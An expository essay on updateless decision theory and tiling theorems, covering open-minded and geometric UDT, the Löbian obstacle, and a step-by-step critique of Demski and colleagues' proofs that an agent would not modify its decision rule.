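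Soto argues that information helps an agent make better choices, but that letting its choices depend on information can make it easier to exploit, so the agent has to trade one risk for the other. In the game of chicken, for example, suppose a player gets 10 for being aggressive when the other yields, 0 for yielding and −50 if both are aggressive. A player known to wait for its opponent's move and choose the best response will face an aggressive opponent and get 0. If its prior gives the opponent a 90 per cent chance of yielding, committing to aggression has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. But two players with this prior will both commit, and each will lose 50.

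Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Learning is then no longer dangerous, but the response is still only as good as the earlier self's beliefs. In a comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto agrees that updatelessness is exactly right for maximising expected value on a given prior. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because bad priors can trap them and they can fail to coordinate with each other.

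Another commenter proposed that agents update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay when Omega tosses a real coin. It would lose at logical counterfactual mugging, but the commenter thought such games would be rare. An agent that foresaw one could build another agent to play it.

Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between learning from computation and learning from observation. The commenter replied that one can draw it at the agent's boundary and count as observation only what arrives through the agent's senses. This definition is clear, but it has the odd consequence that an agent that works out a digit of pi itself will refuse to pay, while one that reads the digit on a calculator's screen may pay. Soto also pointed out that an agent has to choose its commitments early, when it may not have thought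 enough to choose well, and that other agents may not give up the advantages of being updateless about mathematics.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Another compromise is to let the agent improve its prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, describes agents that change some of their probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The original proposal, from July 2023, allowed an agent to revise its prior when it became aware of a new possibility or thought of better principles for choosing priors.

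Demski defended the approach in August 2024 with a repeated version of the mugging. Omega asks for $100 every week based on the same coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed the other way. Many people who would pay once begin to feel foolish after a hundred weeks, but UDT pays every time because the prior odds never change. It does the same if Omega uses one digit of pi instead of a coin.

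One condition Demski considers is that the agent at time t uses the beliefs it would have had, fully updated, at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) = t/10, an agent that learned the result of the toss in week 1 would stop paying after week 10. Demski does not claim that rationality requires this rule. He uses it to show that UDT can conflict with learning, and that applying UDT to a particular problem usually assumes the agent has somehow already learned what situation it is in.

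Demski's main argument for open-mindedness is that people do not know their own priors exactly. Someone designing an updateless agent might be unsure which of two priors to use, one of which would lead to disaster. The designer would want the agent to find out which was right and drop the other, rather than weighting both equally forever. He thinks people should treat their own priors the same way.

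Soto replied that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe, since another agent might punish any of them. Demski answered that an agent can pay on some occasions and refuse on others, and so get part of the benefit of each approach. Soto agreed but noted that the agent still has to choose one or the other for each decision.

Demski gives a calculation that favours paying only sometimes. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will visit five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches instead of the average. If it pays k times, the product is

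(500 − 100k) × (500 + 10,000k)

This is 4.2 million for one payment, 6.15 million for two and 6.1 million for three, so the agent should pay twice. An agent that maximised expected money would pay all five times.

*Geometric UDT*, Demski's 2025 proposal, turns this into a general rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses and uses an updating agent's policy as a fallback. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback.

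The rule matters for an agent that is unsure of its own values. Suppose it gives equal probability to valuing rainbows and valuing puppies, and will find out which world it is in. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows, and filling one with puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies. Suppose also that, under each hypothesis, outcomes in both worlds count equally. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100 on the prior, while making whatever the agent learns it values is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. Ordinary UDT ignores the evidence and makes rainbows in both worlds. Under the fallback, where the agent acts on what it learns, the rainbow hypothesis gets 100 and the puppy hypothesis gets 90. Switching to rainbows everywhere would reduce the puppy hypothesis to 0, so the agent keeps the fallback under the usual bargaining assumption that no party accepts a loss.

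The same assumption has a drawback in counterfactual mugging. The agent refuses to pay if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, because under the heads hypothesis paying can only lose money, but it pays if both outcomes belong to a single hypothesis that the coin is fair. Someone therefore has to decide how to divide the prior into hypotheses, which for logical uncertainty means deciding which mathematical possibilities to group together.

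In *Coherent Care*, a later essay, Demski calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT" and asks which mathematical truths the prior should include. He suggests storing it in the agent's current state, alongside the agent's updated beliefs, so that it can change from one decision to the next.

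## Proved results on agents that trust their own later choices

Demski and colleagues made their conjecture because they wanted to prove that a bounded updateless agent would keep its decision rule even if it could change that rule. They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. More exactly, the agent at one moment of decision trusts itself at another if it would not prefer to make any of a given set of modifications to its self at the other moment.

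Demski and colleagues have four short tiling theorems, which they describe as sketches, for agents with ordinary probabilities. No accepted proof extends any of them to a logically uncertain agent. The most realistic theorem also relies on an assumption that conflicts with additivity whenever the agent is unsure about a later choice that matters.

### Why an agent should want to keep its decision rule

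A decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different theory, as causal decision theory does in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the small box holds $1, the large box may hold $10, and the predictor will examine the agent tonight. A causal agent would want to rewire itself this afternoon to leave the small box, because the rewiring will cause the predictor to fill the large one.

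Soares and Fallenstein worked out that such an agent would modify itself to choose, from then on, whatever would have been best according to the causal links at the moment of the change. It would therefore leave the small box if the predictor examined it after the change, but take both boxes if the predictor had examined it earlier.

The question also arises for AI systems that can alter themselves. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, raises the questions of when such systems would preserve safety-relevant properties, when people could justifiably trust them, and whether they would interfere with human decisions.

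An updateless agent already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, so it seems to have no use for commitments. This was still only an intuition in August 2024, when *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* reported that no tiling theorem for UDT was known.

### Trust by proof and Löb's theorem

Early work on tiling considered agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To trust the successor without checking each of its actions beforehand, the agent would have to prove:

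"If the axioms prove that action a is safe, then a is safe."

By Löb's theorem, which also causes the problem in Troll Bridge, the agent can prove this only if it can already prove that a is safe. It can therefore approve only actions that it has itself proved safe. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page calls this the Löbian obstacle. The agent cannot avoid the obstacle by adopting such statements as axioms for its own reasoning, because a system that proved all of them about itself would also prove every falsehood.

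Trust without any such reasoning leads to a different problem, the procrastination paradox. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, describes an agent that puts off a task forever because it trusts itself to do it later. For example, if the agent has to press a button once, on any day, it can decide every morning to leave it for tomorrow. Demski and Garrabrant also note that the existing results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above some threshold.

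Some researchers still work on the proof-based version. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that an agent could prove its successor will have safety proofs, instead of proving directly that the successor's actions are safe. He notes that others had the same idea more than a decade earlier.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can think a sentence is about 90 per cent likely, given that the agent will later assign it a probability of 0.9, without having to believe the sentence now. Armstrong had no positive tiling result, and Demski and colleagues set out to provide one.

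They also adopt the Vingean Principle, a standard from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 paper on the Löbian obstacle. It requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its later self will do. The agent should be able to trust its later self by reasoning about how that self chooses, just as a chess player can trust a stronger player's next move without knowing what it will be.

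### Self-modifying actions and their look-alikes

In Demski and colleagues' formalism, some of the agent's actions are self-modifying. Each self-modifying action m replaces a fixed set of policy-points with new ones, and it always succeeds. Each m also has a counterpart, m̂, that looks the same to an outside observer but doesn't modify the agent. For example, if m is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, m̂ is the robot pretending to do so.

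The effective policy, eff(π), describes how an agent with policy π would behave outwardly. To find it, one replaces a self-modifying action with its look-alike, writes the changes it would have made directly into the policy, and repeats until no self-modifying actions are left. For example, suppose an agent's policy is to rewire itself in the morning so that it presses green in the evening, when it would otherwise press red. Its effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself in the morning and press green in the evening. Demski and colleagues assume that the procedure always ends in a single result, which excludes modifications that conflict or trigger each other forever.

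In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), the agent instead chooses an ordinary action and its next policy together at every step, so it keeps its present policy only by choosing it again. The main theorem shows that one can design an agent that is able to make any self-modification but chooses to make none. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) applies a similar model to the worst case for agents of limited rationality. It assumes that self-modification does not in itself affect the agent's beliefs, its utility or which beliefs are correct.

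Every tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because no agent would keep its decision rule in a world that punished it for doing so. Demski and colleagues call a problem fair if success depends only on the agent's rationality. It is fair to punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++.

### The first two theorems

Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. It has one assumption:

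- **Policy Fairness:** if two policies have the same effective policy, the agent expects the same utility from each.

For any self-modifying policy π, the policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. By Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) therefore have the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. It may still be indifferent, and none of the four theorems rules out self-modification when there is a tie.

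The proof is correct if the agent has a well-defined expectation for every policy, but it has little to do with trust. UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single calculation, so it has no separate later decision to trust.

Theorem 2 concerns UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time. The example of the red and green buttons shows that such an agent may have good reason to modify itself. If the agent is 80 per cent sure that it will press red the second time, whatever it does now, it values pressing red now at $4 and pressing green now at $2. But if it can press green now and also rewire itself to press green the second time, it values that action at $10 and will take it.

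Theorem 2 keeps Policy Fairness and adds an assumption that excludes such cases:

- **Policy Coordination:** if a policy looks at least as good as the agent's actual policy, then each action in it looks at least as good as the agent's actual action at that observation.

Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at o. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy looks as good as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at o looks at least as good as the action the agent takes. This contradicts the strict preference, because the effective policy's action is not self-modifying.

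This proof is also correct. In the button example, Policy Coordination would require the agent to value pressing green without rewiring at least as highly as pressing green with it, but the agent values the first at $2 and the second at $10. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem because the agent trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are well coordinated, without reasoning about how it makes them.

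### Theorem 3 and its proof

Theorem 3 replaces both assumptions with five others, under which the agent does reason about its decision rule. Let o be the observation at which the agent is choosing, and o′ the observation whose action it could change. We can think of these as "now" and "later", although the formalism has no explicit time. Let w(a, b) be the agent's expected utility given that it takes a non-self-modifying action a now and action b later.

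The proof also needs two descriptions of the later action:

- J is the later action that belongs to the best pair, meaning the pair with the highest w(a, b).
- K is the later action with the highest expected utility on its own, which is the one UDT 1.0 would choose.

The agent can understand both descriptions without knowing which actions they pick out. The five assumptions, in the form the proof needs, are:

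- **Limited Self-Modification:** a self-modifying action m changes exactly one policy-point, at another observation. The action r that it forces there is not itself self-modifying.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** doing m has the same expected utility as doing its look-alike now and r later, E(u | m) = w(m̂, r).
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** for the best choice of a, "a now and J later" has at least as high an expected utility as the best specific pair.
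- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that J and K are the same action.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that its later action will be K.

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.) The proof is a chain of comparisons, in which each maximum over a covers the actions that are not self-modifying:

1. E(u | m) = w(m̂, r), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
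2. This is at most the highest w(a, r) over all a, because m̂ is one of the options.
3. This is at most the highest w(a, b) over all a and b, because r is one of the options.
4. This is at most the highest E(u | a now and J later) over all a, by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. This equals the highest E(u | a now and K later), by Action Coordination.
6. This equals the highest E(u | a now), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

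So m is no better than the best action that leaves the agent unmodified.

The chain is valid, apart from some easily repaired slips in the paper. Demski and colleagues justify line 4 by "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and line 5 by "Weak Action Coordination", neither of which they define, but the assumptions listed above are exactly what those lines need. Their explanations of lines 2 and 3 swap the names of the two actions. They also take maxima over all actions instead of only those available at the given observation. Ties need a consistent rule, because otherwise J and K could differ between two equally good actions.

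An appendix to the paper contains an earlier variant, Theorem 4. It keeps Fine-Grained Fairness, Limited Self-Modification and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, but changes the other two assumptions:

- **Faith in Argmax:** given any specific action at one observation, the agent expects at least as much from "whichever action looks best" at the other as from any action it could name there.
- **Naive Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that learning what it does at one observation would not change which action is best at the other.

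Its proof gives a slightly stronger conclusion, that m is no better than its own look-alike m̂. But Naive Action Coordination fails in the button example even if the agent plays well. If the agent gives its other press a 30 per cent chance of being red, green is worth $7 and red $1.50, so it presses green. This satisfies Action Coordination, which requires only that green belong to the best pair. However, the agent would switch to red if it learned that its other press was red, so Theorem 4 does not apply to it. Demski and colleagues consider Theorem 3 an improvement.

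Both theorems let an agent modify itself only by forcing one specified action at one observation, so it always knows what its modified self would do there. It can't hand over control to a program whose behaviour it hasn't worked out. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post from 2018, gives an example of why an agent might want to. The environment rewards the agent for doing the hamster dance, but the agent only half remembers the steps, so it may want to turn itself into a program that knows the dance. The post avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can first calculate the other program's next move and copy it.

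### Conditions with probability zero

Every expectation in the proof of Theorem 3 is conditional, so each condition needs a positive probability. The agent must think it possible that it will do m, that it will do each alternative to m, and that it will do each pair of actions that the proof compares.

This is hard to combine with Knowledge of Decision Procedure. An agent that knew all its own expectations and could compare them would know which action came out best and be certain of taking it. Every other action would have probability zero, and so no expected utility. The theorem therefore needs an agent that is uncertain about its own probabilities, though those probabilities are otherwise ordinary. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their nested expectations require a probability distribution that assigns probabilities to statements about itself. They suggest using a framework that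 Paul Christiano and others proposed in 2013, although no one could compute its probabilities in practice.

Even an agent that was uncertain in this way could not safely learn the theorem. If it became certain that the assumptions held for it, and its rule was to leave itself unmodified in a tie, it would conclude that it will never do m. Then m would have probability zero, and the left side of the comparison in line 1 would be undefined.

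Demski ran into the same difficulty in *Coherent Care*. He proposes that a decision problem should give an agent beliefs that match what actually happens, and notes that this sets the probability of unchosen actions to zero. An agent that uses conditional expectations then cannot evaluate those actions.

Some theories of probability treat conditional probabilities as basic, so they can be defined even when the condition has probability zero. This would fill the gaps in lines 1 to 3, but it makes lines 5 and 6 less secure. An agent that is certain that J equals K need not remain certain of it after supposing something to which it assigns probability zero. The two certainties would have to hold under every such supposition, which is more than Demski and colleagues assume.

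### Why Faith in Argmax conflicts with additivity

Suppose an agent values a later action x at 6, a later action y at 4, and "whichever I judge best" at 5. It would sacrifice up to 1 unit of utility to force itself to choose x rather than leave the choice open. Faith in Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to value the open choice at 6 or more.

Demski and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption. The agent may not know what it will choose, but it must either know how good the choice will be or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

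With ordinary probabilities, the difficulty is greater than they say. An agent can arrive at 6, 4 and 5 merely by being unsure what it will do. If it thinks that it is equally likely to choose x and y, the law of total expectation gives

E(u) = ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5

Under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do whatever it judges best, so supposing this adds no information and the value stays at 5. Faith in Argmax requires a value of 6, which the agent could reach only by giving y a probability of zero.

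The same argument applies to Faith in Joint Argmax. Let a be the present action for which "a now and J later" is worth most. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure together make the agent certain that it will do J later, so this value is just E(u | a), which is the weighted average

P(b₁ | a) × w(a, b₁) + … + P(bₙ | a) × w(a, bₙ)

over its possible later actions. The assumption requires this average to be at least as high as the best pair of all. An average can equal the highest possible value only if every item with a positive weight has that value. So, given a, every later action the agent considers possible must be equally good. If the agent considers all of them possible, its later choice after a makes no difference. If the choice does make a difference, the agent must be certain that it will avoid every inferior action, and the values of those actions are then zero divided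 by zero.

This consequence, which the paper does not mention, means that Theorem 3 covers fewer cases than it appears to. When a later choice matters, the agent must be certain that it will take one of the actions that are best by its present expectations. It can be uncertain only about which of several equally good actions it will take. This is close to predicting the choice, which the Vingean Principle was meant to make unnecessary.

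It also affects the conjecture about logically uncertain agents. An agent with non-additive expectations could value x at 6, y at 4 and the open choice at 6 while unsure which it will choose. If its expectations were exactly additive and it were still unsure, they would violate Faith in Argmax. Additivity therefore cannot be added to the assumptions of Theorem 3 as they stand, and a tiling theorem for a logically uncertain agent with additive expectations will need a weaker form of faith.

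*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* requires only that the expected utility of "I take an action" equal that of the action the agent will actually take. An additive agent can satisfy this if it predicts itself correctly. The post's example of an agent that fails is a causal agent that plays matching pennies against a powerful predictor and always loses. The agent gives heads and tails an expected utility of 0.5 each, because it imagines changing its action while the predictor's stays fixed, but it expects 0 from "I take an action". These can't be conditional expectations that obey additivity, because any weighted average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, not 0.

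The post's proof has the same problem with improbable actions. It fails if the agent sometimes explores, because the agent then does not always take the action with the highest value. But if the agent never explores, the conditional expectations for other actions become unreliable.

### Trusting better estimates

An agent has a better reason to leave a choice open if it expects to know more later. Suppose that its later estimate of x will be 8 or 4, with equal chance, and its later estimate of y will be 5. Forcing itself to choose x is worth the average estimate, 6. If it leaves the choice open, it will choose x when the estimate is 8 and y when the estimate of x is 4, so it expects

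½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5

This is the standard argument that free information is worth having. It seems to let us derive self-trust from coherent expectations instead of assuming faith. Let X and Y be the utilities that actions x and y would lead to, and let X′ and Y′ be the agent's later estimates of them. The later self chooses the action with the higher estimate, so the estimated value of its choice is max(X′, Y′).

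An agent could expect 6 from X′, 5 from Y′ and 5.5 from max(X′, Y′) without violating additivity, because a maximum is not a sum. Monotonicity rules this out by requiring that if one quantity can never be below another, its expectation is not below the other's either. Since max(X′, Y′) is never below X′, its expectation must be at least 6.

The result also follows from additivity and non-negativity together:

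E(max(X′, Y′)) = E(X′) + E(max(X′, Y′) − X′)

The last term is the expected gain from being able to switch to y. It cannot be negative, and here it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. We could expect even a logically uncertain agent to recognize that a maximum is at least as large as each of the values being compared, so monotonicity is a weak requirement here.

These facts are only about estimates. To conclude that leaving the choice open will lead to more utility, the agent also has to trust the estimates. It must trust them in each case where it would act on them, not just on average. Suppose that x is really worth 4 whenever its estimate is 8, and 8 whenever its estimate is 4. The average of X and the average of X′ are both 6. But the later self will choose x when it is worth 4, and will choose y, worth 5, when x is worth 8. It will get 4.5 on average, so the agent should force itself to choose x,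 which gives 6. This can happen even if the agent's expectations are additive and monotone.

If the agent trusts its estimates in each case, it can split the utility of the open choice into the part from cases where it chooses x and the part from cases where it chooses y, then replace the true values in each part with the estimates. Additivity lets it add the two parts, which gives 6.5.

The argument has three further requirements:

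- The agent must actually follow its later estimates, and making them must cost nothing.
- Nobody may reward or punish the agent for leaving its choice open.
- For an updateless agent, X and Y have to include effects in every branch. The calculation that shows how a coin or a digit of pi came out is trustworthy, but an agent facing counterfactual mugging should not let it settle whether to pay.

Trust is the hardest of these conditions to prove for a bounded agent. The 2018 post assumed a version of it. Its author considered this version false in general but plausible when the condition in question is settled by the time of the later decision, and later became less confident. Logical inductors have a self-trust theorem of roughly this kind, but it holds only in the limit and uses weights that change continuously. A choice between x and y instead switches abruptly when one estimate overtakes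 the other. This may matter little in practice, since an agent that switched gradually when its estimates were within 0.01 of each other would lose at most 0.01 in estimated value.

Coherent expectations and trust therefore support leaving the choice open, but they do not imply Faith in Argmax. In the example, the agent chooses x only when its estimate is 8, so its expected utility given that it chooses x is 8. Faith in Argmax would require the open choice to be worth at least 8, but it is worth only 6.5.

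Fine-Grained Fairness fails too. Under it, a modification that makes the agent choose x must have the same value as choosing x freely, which is 8. But the modification makes the agent choose x even when the estimate of x is 4, so its value is only 6. Choosing x freely is worth more because it is evidence that x is good, unlike being forced to choose it.

An agent that valued the modification at 6 and the open choice at 6.5 would not want to modify itself, even though it meets neither assumption. A better theorem could compare these two values directly. To do this, the agent would need an expected value for x that does not treat choosing x as evidence that x is good. Additivity does not provide this, which is one of the things researchers wanted from a theory of logical counterfactuals.

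### Later versions of the theorems

Demski published a second tiling paper, *Communication & Trust*, in 2025. According to his *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (January 2026), the paper removes the separate class of self-modifying actions that always succeed. Instead, the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since ordinary actions such as hitting one's head can also change how one thinks. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

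In notes posted as abramdemski (2025), Demski traces the paper to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that an updateless agent's instances might communicate with each other. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he started over several times. In *Coherent Care*, he was still choosing among ideas for his next tiling theorem.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the unreviewed draft that uses real-value coherence and universal instantiation, seems to be the only attempt to extend Theorem 3 to a logically uncertain agent. It first lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by some amount ε. This adds an extra ε to line 4 of the proof, which remains unchanged through the later lines. The agent may therefore prefer to modify itself, but the strength of that preference is at most ε.

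This part of the draft is sound and fits the calculation above. If the agent gives itself a 99 per cent chance of choosing x instead of 50, with x worth 6 and y worth 4, the open choice is worth 5.98 and ε is only 0.02. The error shrinks as the agent gets better at predicting that it will choose well. The draft argues that this happens with experience. If the best pair of actions beats every other pair by a fixed margin, the agent eventually chooses it in all but a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero.

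Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure can also fail slightly. For utilities between 0 and 1, the draft bounds the resulting error on each line by the sum of the assumption's probabilities of failing given each of the two conditions that the line compares. A small overall probability of failure can become large when conditioned on something unlikely, so the draft needs conditions whose probabilities don't shrink to zero.

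Fine-Grained Fairness lets an agent learn what an irreversible modification is worth without ever trying it. The agent can take the look-alike action instead, later choose the action that the modification would have forced, and observe the result. But if choosing that action freely is evidence that it is good, as in the example with x at 8 or 4, the agent will overestimate the modification however often it repeats the test. The draft avoids this by giving each pair of actions a fixed average utility, so that choosing an action gives no further evidence about its value.

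The draft also assumes that a modification changes one policy-point while the agent keeps the same logical inductor. A successor with its own inductor would have a second set of prices, and the proof does not cover trust between the two inductors.
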